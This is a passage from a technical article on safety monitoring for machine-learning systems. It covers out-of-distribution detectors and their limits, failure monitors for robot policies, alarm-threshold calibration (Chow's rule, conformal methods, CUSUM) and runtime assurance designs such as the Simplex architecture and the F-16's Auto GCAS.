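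Adding a class for "none of these" has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since they resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### New objects and changed conditions

A sofa on the road and a foggy morning can both fall outside the training distribution, but in different ways. The sofa is a semantic shift, a kind of object for which the classifier has no correct label. Fog is a covariate shift, as night was for the drone trained on daytime images. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, notes that most researchers use "out-of-distribution" to mean new classes. A detector with excellent published results may therefore never have been tested on fog.

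The scores react somewhat to changed conditions. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that many detectors' scores vary with the strength of a covariate shift, although most respond mainly to new classes. But a single score does not identify the cause. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several kinds of shift on the same CIFAR-10 models. The detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, but the scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily. The cause matters because a car should slow down for fog but steer around a sofa or stop.

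Making a classifier robust to changed conditions also makes those changes harder to detect from its answers. Engineers design and train a classifier to give the same answer at dusk as by day. The better they succeed, the less warning a score based on those answers can give that the light has changed. For lighting and weather, it is often better to measure the condition directly, as with the visibility estimate in the fog example.

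Researchers also sort unfamiliar objects by how much they resemble the familiar ones. For a classifier of road vehicles, a cargo tricycle would be near OOD and a page of handwriting would be far OOD. Near OOD inputs are usually harder to detect. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that its detector had an AUROC of 0.97 on images of textures (far) and 0.84 on a set of images of objects similar to ImageNet's classes (near). At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector missed 18% of the textures and 61% of the similar objects.

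The near and far labels reflect human judgement, however, and may not match how hard the inputs are for a network to detect. *AOE* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-100, the maximum softmax probability does slightly worse on the far sets than on the near ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.80.

### What current benchmarks show

The older methods did reasonably well on far OOD images. On ResNet-50, a network from the mid-2010s, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists average AUROCs of 0.85 for the maximum softmax probability, 0.89 for energy and 0.74 for the original Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis scores have since overtaken the others, helped by newer networks and by scaling features to length one.

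Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a much harder test from ImageNet's labelling errors. They found 655 images in its validation set that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but is labelled as an electric ray. These images come from the same source as the familiar ones, so a detector cannot rely on differences in how two datasets were collected. They are also close to a worst case, because people had already mistaken each of them for a familiar class.

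The table gives results for EVA02-L, the most accurate supervised network in the study, with the best of 21 detectors for each figure.

| Unfamiliar images | Miss rate at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNat-OOD) | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| Objects checked by hand (NINCO) | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| Textures | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 0.833 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

These figures are optimistic, because nobody can pick the best detector for an object before it appears. AUROC is a poor guide for a safety monitor because it averages over every possible threshold, including those with too many false alarms to be usable. In the bottom two rows, for example, Fi-ImageNet-1k has the slightly better AUROC but by far the worse miss rate. Across all eight supervised networks, the lowest miss rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 64.4%.

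Errors in a benchmark can also mislead. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a near-OOD benchmark that included one of the training classes among its "unfamiliar" images, and fixing this raised the AUROC from 0.326, worse than guessing, to 0.911. Detector rankings also change between settings. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector for models that link images with text depends on both the subject matter and the underlying model.

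Success with images may not carry over to other data at all. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict material properties, no detector achieved an average AUROC above 0.55.

### The case that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that better scoring methods would not fix out-of-distribution detectors, because the problem lies in what a classifier learns. These detectors are meant to identify inputs from a different distribution than the training data, but they measure something else. A detector that uses logits measures how unsure the model is about which of its classes to choose. One that uses features measures how far the input is from the training examples in a space the model learned for telling those classes apart. Either measurement can be normal for an unfamiliar input and abnormal for a familiar one.

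Their clearest demonstration uses a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. They then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could detect dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the network never learned any, and its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats.

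A detector can also mistake familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a model's confidence in any one label is rightly low. Li and colleagues tested how well scores based on the logits separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones, and the AUROC was only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error a better score could remove by training an "oracle", a simple classifier that learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar features using examples of both. They did this for four ImageNet networks and three sets of unfamiliar images. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because the oracle can draw only a straight boundary through the feature space and a curved one might do better. But the oracle is still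 a generous standard for most purposes, since a real detector has no unfamiliar examples to learn from.

They also measured how much error came from using the wrong features. They reduced each network's features to between 32 and 256 combined dimensions, computed from familiar and unfamiliar images together, and kept the number that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. The networks' features therefore already contained useful information, but the standard distance obscured it by including features that did not help.

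The best features for detection depend on the kind of unfamiliar image. On one network, the 32 dimensions that worked best for new ImageNet-like objects made detection of textures, plants and animals much worse. Choosing the features therefore requires knowing what kinds of unfamiliar images will appear, but a general OOD detector is supposed to work without that knowledge.

### Replies, and detectors for specified shifts

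Larger models, trained on far more than three classes, are better at detecting unfamiliar objects. But Li and colleagues found that even a very large one, pre-trained on images from across the internet, left an oracle error of over 5% on the harder objects. Some of the gain from broad training also arises because the training data included the "unfamiliar" objects. EVA02-L misses only 18.8% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, a set of new objects on which Li and colleagues' models did badly, but its training included ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which those images come. A car maker may welcome this, since a model trained on images of sofas is safer around sofas, but the result is not evidence about objects that the training left out.

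A stronger reply is to accept the criticism and stop trying to detect everything. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four meanings of "out-of-distribution" and ask researchers to state which kind of shift their work covers. Engineers often know a good deal about what could go wrong, so they can collect images of fog, snow, glare and dirty lenses and train a detector for each. The oracle results support this approach because they show how much better a detector can do once somebody has specified the shift.

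Rozumnyi and colleagues provide even more striking evidence. They tested models that compare an image with written labels, using a score equal to the share of the total similarity that falls on familiar labels:

*s*(*x*) = (similarity to familiar labels) / (similarity to familiar labels + similarity to outlier labels)

With no outlier labels, the best detectors for eight such models missed an average of 77.8% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images. The average fell to 58.6% with plausible outlier labels from a language model, and to 13.8% with the correct labels, where the best model missed 6.0%. So the models could distinguish the fish from the electric ray when given the fish's name. No deployed system will have a complete list of outlier labels, but a list of likely hazards could still help detect many outliers.

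Treating a detector for specified shifts as a general one is dangerous. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted detectors on images from an unfamiliar dataset. A simple detector that used the features of ImageNet models had an average AUROC of 0.989 on other images from that dataset, but 0.917 on a dataset it had never seen. For CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a score fitted without unfamiliar data. The detectors had mostly learned to recognise a particular dataset. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did no such harm, so the problem comes from fitting more than one constant.

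Testing a fog detector on new fog images gives good evidence of how well it detects fog, but hardly any of how well it detects smoke. A detector may still miss a shift that was specified in advance, as Tesla's crashes in poor visibility showed.

Another reply is that a safety monitor should be judged by whether it catches the model's errors, not by whether it detects inputs from a different distribution. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues for this and found that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety. *TASTE* (2026) likewise tests whether a detector can distinguish shifts that harm the model's predictions from those that don't. By this standard, the maximum softmax probability correctly flagged the half-hidden vehicle in the worked example, which was a false alarm for OOD detection, because the model had only about an even chance of naming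 the vehicle correctly. The score still failed to flag the sofa, which the model was certain to get wrong.

I think that Li and colleagues' argument defeats the general-purpose detector as a sole safeguard.

### What a detector adds to a safety argument

Engineers usually justify a system's safety to regulators and customers with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The argument holds only while the system is inside its operational design domain and the assumptions made during design remain true. According to Hodge and colleagues, an out-of-distribution detector provides evidence about those assumptions, both before release and while the system runs.

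Before release, a detector can expose gaps in the training data, which engineers can fill by collecting more examples or avoid by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD). The detector's accuracy can also be a release criterion. At runtime, an alarm can trigger a fallback or bring in a person, and engineers can use recorded alarms to update the model and the safety case.

How much a detector helps depends on which boundary an input has crossed. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign recogniser built for Europe. A detector may catch a Chinese sign, which is outside the ODD, or a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images. It is much less likely to catch a sign that is in the training data but that the model failed to learn, which requires a monitor that detects errors directly.

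A detector can also raise needless alarms. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions under white ceilings and becomes uncertain under black ones. Stopping it there would add no safety, and its operators would learn to ignore the alarm. The effect of a detector's error also depends on the rest of the system, but most research evaluates only the detector's accuracy.

The argument is convincing only if the requirement on the detector is specific. Hodge and colleagues recommend stating a target error rate instead of a vague aim such as "a robust OOD detector", and they consider a low miss rate more important than a high AUROC. The detector must also be fast, because an alarm is useless if it comes after the car has reached a sofa in the road. Few papers report how long their detectors take to run, and even fewer report the worst-case time.

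The published error rates are also measured on single inputs, but a car's camera produces a continuous stream. At ten frames per second, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, so the safety case also has to cover how the system combines scores over time.

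## Detecting failure over time and setting the alarm threshold

A robot can succeed in unfamiliar conditions and fail in familiar ones, so robotics researchers have moved from detecting new inputs to predicting whether the robot is about to fail at its task. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings, the network kept the pole upright even though the motion looked very unlike the training data.

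A failure monitor also has to look at more than one moment. A gripper closing beside a cup looks normal in any single image, but if it has closed on nothing five times in a row, the task is failing.

### Checking a robot's actions and progress

A robot's policy is the program that turns its observations into actions. Many policies learn by imitating human demonstrations. Because people do the same task in different ways, these policies generate actions partly at random. Such a policy might plan a path to the left or the right of the same obstacle, and either would be fine. It plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first few and then plans again.

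*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sentinel, a monitor that checks consistency and progress. The consistency check, STAC, compares successive plans. If a robot plans 16 steps and carries out eight, its next plan covers the remaining eight again. STAC samples many versions of both plans and measures how much the two sets differ over the shared steps. Large differences suggest erratic behaviour, such as repeatedly switching between left and right. STAC adds up the differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

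A robot can also fail while behaving consistently, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. Sentinel's progress check sends the video so far, the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. One such model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but too slow for one about to hit something.

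In one simulated test, two mobile robots had to close a box. When the boxes had unfamiliar dimensions, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three baseline detectors, which compared the robots' observations with those from successful runs, flagged all of these successes as failures. Over familiar and unfamiliar boxes together, STAC caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. It caught only 44% of failures in tests where the policy mostly failed consistently, and adding the progress check raised this to 93%. On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. With only ten failures, the true miss rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

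Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, mostly score the robot's observations instead. Their system, FAIL-Detect, uses only successful runs, because robots fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of them all. Its most reliable score, logpZO, comes from a network that learns to turn observations from successful runs into noise with a standard bell-curve distribution. The network tends to turn unfamiliar observations into values unusually far from zero, so the score is the sum of the squared values.

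FAIL-Detect was tested on four simulated tasks, sometimes with the camera raised by 10 cm partway through, and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. With the best failure score chosen for each setting, FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best score isn't known in advance. STAC, one of the baselines, needed 1.45 seconds of computation per step, against 0.04 seconds or less for logpZO, and in simulation STAC usually raised its alarm only after a successful run would have ended.

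*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only when both the observations and the actions look wrong over a short window of time. To score observations, FIPER trains one network on successful runs to copy the output of another network with fixed random weights. The copy is poor on unfamiliar observations. To score actions, FIPER samples many plans and estimates their entropy. If half the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, the actions vary widely but form two tight groups, so the entropy is low. The entropy is high when the plans are scattered.

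The table gives averages over three simulated and two real tasks. Detection time is the share of the time limit that had passed when the monitor flagged a failing run.

| Monitor | What it scores | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | Observations and actions | 78% | 30% |
| logpZO | Observations | 69% | 35% |
| STAC | Actions | 68% | 42% |
| RND-A | Actions | 62% | 34% |
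| PCA-kmeans | Observations | 61% | 9% |

PCA-kmeans, which measures the distance to clusters of familiar observations, detected failures quickly only because it flagged about three-quarters of successful runs. FIPER caught 92% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. A version of FIPER that raised an alarm when either of its two scores was high caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs.

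### Signals inside the model

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions directly into robot movements. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested whether the internal activity of one such model shows that a failure is near. They changed only the image that the model received from a simulator. The simulated objects, physics, instruction and success rule stayed the same, and paired runs began from identical states, so the effect of the changed image could be separated from that of a harder task.

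Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the model's successes from 57 in 100 runs to 17. The model succeeded in all 100 runs with altered colours, which is hard to reconcile with only 57 successes on unaltered images.

Mahato and Ren then trained a linear classifier on the activity of one layer to recognise the last steps before a failure. Its AUROC was 0.972 on failed runs with the rectangle. A baseline that measured how much the model's actions varied under small changes to the image scored 0.496, no better than guessing. When a shifted image caused the failures instead, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.689. The training and test runs also shared the same tasks, starting states and random seed, so the high figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would work on new runs.

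Despite its AUROC, this monitor raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run on unaltered images. Some may have been justified, since the model often failed on those images too. But Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on a calibration run, which allows alarms on up to 5% of steps, and each run had more than a hundred steps.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) try to predict when an object detector misses a person. They labelled each training image by whether the detector had missed anyone, then trained a monitor to predict that label by comparing the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model. The monitor treats disagreement between the two sets of features as a warning.

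The detector found 64.3% of the people in ordinary photographs. With the monitor's threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it found 84.5% of the people in the photographs the monitor accepted. Three out-of-distribution detectors barely helped, and the best raised the share from 64.3% to only 65.5%. The monitor helped less on six unfamiliar kinds of image, including sketches, cartoons and bad weather, where the detector found an average of 29.1% of the people in all images and 34.2% in accepted ones. In bad weather, it still missed more than a quarter of the people in accepted images. Training a monitor on real failures works well when new failures resemble the old ones, but much less well when the conditions also change.

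### Predicting a violation of the safety requirement

Lin and colleagues monitor the safety requirement directly. In one of their tests, a simulated car must stay more than 0.3 metres from the walls of a corridor. A network predicts its next five positions from its last five. The monitor calculates the safety margin by subtracting 0.3 metres from the smallest predicted distance to a wall. If the predicted distances are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.35 metres, the margin is 0.05 metres. Because predictions can be wrong, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the margin is smaller than an allowance for error, *C*. With *C* at 0.1 metres, it would raise an alarm here even though the network predicts no violation.

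An unfamiliar sensor reading triggers this monitor only if it leads the car towards a wall. When five of the car's 21 laser distance readings were missing, the network's predictions alone caught 48% of violations. Adapting *C* during the run and retraining the network on its largest errors raised this to 94% and gave an average warning of 4.75 steps out of a possible five.

However, the monitor had the exact positions of the car and the walls, whereas a car in fog cannot calculate its distance to a lorry that its cameras have not detected.

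### The cost rule for acting or abstaining

All these monitors compare a score with a threshold. If the score is the probability *p* that an action is right, a rule that Chow published in 1970 gives the best threshold. Suppose a wrong action costs 1, a right action costs nothing and abstaining costs *c*. Acting then has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so the system should act only if 1 − *p* is less than *c*, or in other words:

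*p* > 1 − *c*

If *c* is 0.2, the system should act when *p* is above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same whether *p* is 88% or 96%.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a general form of the rule in which *c* varies with the input, so for a car it can depend on where the car would stop. Suppose a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop on an empty hard shoulder. Then *c* is 0.001, and the car should continue only if it is more than 99.9% likely to avoid a crash. If a needless stop in the middle lane is 50 times as bad as one on the shoulder, *c* is 0.05 there, and the car should continue if it is more than 95% likely to avoid a crash. A car that is 98% likely to avoid a crash should therefore stop if it can use the shoulder, but continue if it could only stop in the middle lane.

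Chow's rule needs the true probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes as impossible to know exactly in practice. A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute. The rule still helps designers decide how cautious a system should be, but they have to measure how often a given threshold produces false alarms and misses.

### Why a low false alarm rate can still be too high

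A monitor that checks for problems ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If its false alarm rate is 0.1% per check, it raises 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. To average one false alarm in 100 hours, it would need a rate of about one in 3.6 million checks. Consecutive readings tend to be alike, so the false alarms would probably come in bursts, but the average rate would be the same.

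Rates per trip can be just as misleading when exits from the domain are rare. Suppose one trip in 1,000 leaves the domain, and a detector raises an alarm on 95% of those trips and on 5% of the others. In 100,000 trips, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip leaves the domain | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Trip stays inside | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (about 2%) are correct. Catching every exit would hardly change that share, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% per trip would raise it to 49%.

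Even when only 2% of alarms are correct, an alarm makes it about 19 times as likely as before that the system has left its validated domain. That may justify slowing down, which has little downside, but it is a poor reason to stop in a live lane.

Published tests can hide this problem because they contain so many failures. In the chair-pushing test, half the runs failed, so 10 of Sentinel's 11 alarms were right. If only one run in 1,000 failed and the monitor had the same error rates, about 1% of its alarms would be right.

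### Conformal calibration step by step

Unlike Chow's rule, conformal calibration doesn't require the score to be a probability. To limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs, an engineer would:

1. Collect successful runs that played no part in training the score, say 50 of them.
2. Record the highest score that each run reached.
3. Sort the 50 values from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply 51 by 0.95 and round up, which gives 49, and use the 49th value as the threshold.
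5. Raise an alarm in a new run as soon as its score exceeds the threshold.

With *n* calibration runs and a false alarm limit of α, the threshold is the value at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The reasoning depends only on ranks. If a new successful run resembles the other 50, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined order. It exceeds the 49th calibration value only if it takes one of the top two places, and the probability of that is 2/51, or 3.9%. Because the method uses each run's highest score, the limit applies to the whole run, however many checks it contains.

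Small calibration sets cannot guarantee a low false alarm rate. With ten runs, even setting the threshold at the highest observed value guarantees only a rate of at most 1/11, or 9.1%. A 5% guarantee needs at least 19 runs, and a 0.1% guarantee needs 999. Agia et al. and Römer et al. both calibrated their real-robot monitors on just ten runs. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a higher false alarm rate.

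Normal scores may rise and fall during a task, so some monitors use a threshold that varies with time. Xu and colleagues split their successful runs into two groups. They use one to find the average score μ_t and a typical spread *s*_t at each time *t*. For every run in the other group, they find the largest deviation from the average, measured in units of *s*_t, and take a high quantile *h* of these values. The threshold is then:

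μ_t + *h* × *s*_t

Say *h* is 1.8. If scores average 2 with a spread of 0.5 while the robot reaches for a cup, the threshold is 2.9. If they average 6 with a spread of 2 while it grips the cup, the threshold is 9.6. A score of 5 would trigger an alarm during the reach but not during the grip.

*FailureSpot* (2026) also uses a varying threshold, calibrated on successful runs of familiar tasks. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses a constant one because its runs vary too much in length for a threshold that depends on elapsed time.

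If the threshold is set at the 95th percentile separately at each moment, a successful run has many chances to exceed it. The FIPER results in the table above use such thresholds, which the method's guarantee does not cover. With a properly calibrated band, the share of successful runs that raised an alarm fell from 35% to 16%, but the share of failures caught also fell, from 92% to 72%.

### Combining successive readings

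A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious readings. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a general way to do this in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. Each reading adds the following amount to a running total:

log(probability of the reading outside the domain / probability of the reading inside it)

Wald's test ends when the total is high enough to accept one explanation or low enough to accept the other. A car's monitor has to keep running, so a related method called CUSUM resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. Long stretches of normal driving then can't offset new evidence of a problem.

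Suppose a visibility score is high in 5% of readings inside the domain and in 50% outside it. A high reading adds log(0.50/0.05), or 2.3, to the total, and a normal one subtracts 0.64. With the alarm set at 6, one high reading from zero doesn't trigger it, but three in a row bring the total to 6.9 and do. Outside the domain, the total rises by an average of 0.83 per reading, so at ten readings a second the alarm usually comes within about a second.

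This arithmetic treats the readings as independent. But a smear on the lens can make every reading high for minutes, and the monitor would count the same evidence repeatedly. Engineers therefore need to calibrate the alarm level on whole recorded trips instead of shuffled individual readings.

Römer and colleagues compared several ways of combining scores. Using only the latest score wrongly flagged most of the successful runs. Adding up scores from the start of a run improved accuracy but delayed detection, and they found that it worked mainly because failing runs last longer and so reach higher totals. A sliding window gave earlier warnings but more false alarms than the full total. Agia and colleagues had chosen the full total because it can pick up slight jitter that persists throughout a run. The window seems the better choice for a robot that may hit a person.

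Combining different monitors also changes the error rates. If two monitors each have a 5% false alarm rate per run, responding to either one's alarm can produce a combined rate of up to 10%. Requiring both to raise an alarm keeps the rate at 5% or below, but a failure that only one detects goes unreported.

### What the guarantees cover after a domain exit

The argument from ranks assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which means that the order of the runs carries no information. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) states this condition for a monitor that stops a robot when its predicted chance of success is low. Leaving the validated domain can break the condition just when the monitor is needed.

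Xu and colleagues saw this on their real robot. They calibrated thresholds under ordinary conditions, then gave the robot either a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it or a green towel, when it had trained on white and grey ones. Most monitors did worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these successes were slow or jerky enough that they should perhaps count as failures. In simulation, thresholds calibrated the same way still worked after the camera moved.

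One remedy is to calibrate on a wider range of conditions. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with distracting objects, clutter and reworded instructions to both the training and calibration data. This improved detection for every policy tested, but it did not always produce a good monitor. For one policy on a real robot, the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.54, still below the 0.73 that predicting failure on every run would have scored.

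The original false alarm limit still holds while conditions remain like those in the calibration set. An alarm therefore means that the run is either unlike the calibration runs or one of the few ordinary runs with an unusually high score. But calibrating a threshold only on successes doesn't limit how often it misses failures, even inside the domain.

Limiting misses requires examples of failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides 3,180 robot runs annotated with the time each failure began. Its method looks for a threshold that meets two targets with high probability, one for false alarms and one for the share of failures caught before they begin. On familiar tasks, both targets held every time the method certified a threshold. On unfamiliar tasks, the false alarm target held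 in 40–86% of cases, depending on the setting, which is too unreliable to call a guarantee but much better than the baselines' 0–21%.

Lin and colleagues use adaptive conformal prediction, which makes no assumption about how conditions change. It adjusts the allowance *C* after seeing whether earlier predictions were right. If δ is the target error rate and *e*_t is 1 when the allowance at step *t* was too small and 0 otherwise, the working error rate changes as follows:

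δ_(t+1) = δ_t + γ(δ − *e*_t)

A lower working rate means a larger allowance. With the settings δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each error lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and each correct prediction raises it by 0.0005. These changes balance only when one prediction in ten is wrong. The average error rate over *T* steps is therefore at most 0.1 + 21/*T* under any conditions.

This guarantee is useful only over many steps. The limit is about 11% over 2,000 steps and 20.5% over 200, but over 20 steps it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. At ten steps a second, 20 steps take two seconds, which is long enough for a car to drive into a fog bank. The method also adjusts only after each prediction has been checked against the outcome, which is too late if an error has already caused a crash.

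The larger allowance also produces more false alarms. When Lin and colleagues added heavy noise to the corridor car's laser readings, 97% of alarms were correct with no allowance and 61% with the adaptive one. Retraining the prediction network raised the second figure to 79%, but retraining requires data from the new conditions, which a car does not have when it first encounters them.

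## Keeping a system inside a safety envelope

Engineers can limit what a system does instead of judging whether its inputs look familiar or its task is failing. They define a safety envelope, the set of states from which a trusted controller can still prevent harm. A state includes position, speed and whatever else affects what happens next. The main controller operates freely inside the envelope, and a separate mechanism intervenes before the system leaves it.

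### Stopping distance as an envelope

For a car on a straight road, the stopping distance marks the edge of the envelope. A car travelling at *v* metres per second that takes ρ seconds to start braking, and then slows by *b* metres per second every second, needs this distance to stop:

*d* = *v*ρ + *v*²/(2*b*)

A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) that brakes at 4 m/s² after a one-second delay needs 25 + 78 = 103 metres to stop. When fog cuts visibility to 80 metres, the car is outside its safety envelope, even if the road ahead is empty. If a stationary lorry came into view at 80 metres, the car would hit it at about 49 km/h.

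A system can be obeying a safety rule now and still be unable to keep obeying it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car driving toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

### The Simplex architecture

In the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001, an untrusted main controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system. A simpler, verified backup controller can keep the system safe, and a switching rule determines which of the two is in control. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes.

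In the basic version that Hobbs and colleagues set out, the rule predicts the state that the main controller's next action would lead to. If that state is inside the envelope, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the backup takes over. The system provably stays inside the envelope because it starts there, and both the backup and every action the rule allows keep it there.

The rule has to look ahead because the backup needs time to work. Suppose the car is 105 metres from a stationary lorry at 25 m/s, and the rule runs ten times a second. The car needs 103.1 metres to stop, so it is still inside its envelope. But the rule must switch to the backup now, because if the main controller holds its speed for another tenth of a second, the car will be 102.5 metres away and will hit the lorry at about 8 km/h even with the backup braking. After a full second's delay, the car would be 80 metres away and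 would hit the lorry at 49 km/h.

Instead of checking each action, engineers can shrink the envelope by the most the state can change in one step, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains. Here the largest change is 2.5 metres, so the backup would take over as soon as the distance fell below 105.6 metres.

Engineers who build a system this way can replace the main controller without verifying the backup and the switch again. This is valuable when the main controller is a neural network, which they may retrain every few weeks and can rarely verify. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. A poor one would keep triggering the backup, leaving the system safe but useless.

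A system can use a backup that was not verified in advance if it checks the backup's plans at runtime, as *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows. In designs of this kind, the system takes a new action only if the backup has proposed a complete escape route from the resulting state and the route passes the checks. Otherwise, the system follows the last route that passed. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and occasionally produced unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

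### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance, and it has already saved lives. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

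Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. It intervenes when that path, with a buffer added, meets the terrain. The designers wanted it to act as late as possible, because one pilot had warned that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An intervention with less time than that to spare isn't a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. Their requirements put doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third.

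ASTM F3269, a standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, applies the Simplex pattern to several hazards at once, each with its own backup. These backups can conflict. If a drone is about to hit the ground and also about to enter a no-fly zone, a rule that deals with the most urgent danger first may prevent the crash by sending the drone into the zone. An integrated design could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost more. The first version of the standard covered switching between controllers, and the second also allows systems that adjust a command instead of replacing it.

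### Finding the envelope with reachability analysis

Most envelopes are harder to calculate than a stopping distance. Reachability analysis computes every state a system could reach from its current one, given the actions it can take and the disturbances it might meet. Engineers can also run the analysis backwards from collisions to find the states from which no action can prevent a crash. The remaining states form the largest possible envelope.

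The general method solves an equation over a grid of states, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 100 values for each variable, three variables give a million grid points, and eight, the number in a simplified aircraft model, give 10^16.

Some systems do a smaller calculation while running. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, a car switches to its backup if the set of positions it could reach overlaps an obstacle or the positions another car could reach.

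It is cheaper still to simulate only the backup. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, score a state *x* by the smallest safety margin on the backup's path:

*h*_I(*x*) = min(smallest *h* along the path over the next *T* seconds, *h*_b at the end of the path)

Here *h* is the margin to the safety limit, such as metres above a minimum altitude. The second margin, *h*_b, is zero or more if the path ends in a small set of states that the backup can maintain indefinitely, such as standing still for a car or circling for an aeroplane. If *h*_I is zero or more, the backup can reach such a state without breaking the limit on the way. This calculation handles complicated systems, but the prediction becomes less reliable as the simulated path gets longer.

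### Control barrier functions

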